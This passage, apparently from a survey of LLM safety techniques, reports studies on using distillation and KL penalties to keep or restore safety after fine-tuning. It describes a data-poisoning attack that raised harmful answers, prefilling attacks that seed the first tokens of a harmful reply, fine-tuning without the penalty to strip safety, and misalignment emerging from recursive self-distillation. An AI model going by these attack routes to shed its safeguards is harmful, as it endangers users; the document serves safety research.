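### When the original model is flawed

Distillation from the original model preserves its faults along with its strengths. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, repaired models that an attacker had trained on database queries mixed with harmful answers. The original model served as the teacher on harmful prompts, and the attacked model as the teacher on database queries. Without its usual chat format, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 29.6% of harmful prompts harmfully. The attack raised this to 61.0%, and the repair lowered it to 26.0% without reducing accuracy on the queries. The repair thus restored the original's level of safety, which was poor in that format. A repaired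 model can still be safer than the original. With the attacker's format, the original Gemma model gave harmful answers to 49.9% of prompts, while a model repaired in that format did so for only 9.3%.

Protecting the first few tokens has the same weakness. If someone supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat continues harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and a constraint that preserves its opening words doesn't change that. Qi and colleagues reduced the figure to 2.8% by training on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning, along with the original model's own answers to harmless instructions. An engineer using a KL penalty can likewise exempt the examples meant to correct a flaw.

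Another option is to prompt the teacher. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave a frozen copy of the model extra safety instructions and trained the model to match that copy without seeing the instructions. This balanced safety and reasoning better than other forms of distillation, by up to 8.9 points on the smaller models. The method can only work if the model already behaves more safely when prompted.

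Regularly replacing the anchor with the latest model is riskier. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that repeated self-distillation on harmless data can weaken safety.

### When the fine-tuner drops the penalty

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can add a penalty to every job, as Qi and colleagues recommend. But customers with unusual but legitimate tasks, such as the altered algebra, might get a model that has learned nothing. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it without the penalty.

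Earlier use of the penalty offers little protection against this. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment spread again after very little further training without the penalty.

Safety that a model learns during pretraining may last longer than safety added afterwards. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred it from a teacher model with safety-focused pretraining to an ordinary student model with 1.7 billion parameters, by training the student to match the teacher on answers the student had written. After further fine-tuning, the student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for a model that had received its safety training after pretraining. When the teacher had also received safety training only after pretraining, the student complied with 15.8%. The benefit was less complete for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which still complied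 with 11.9% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.
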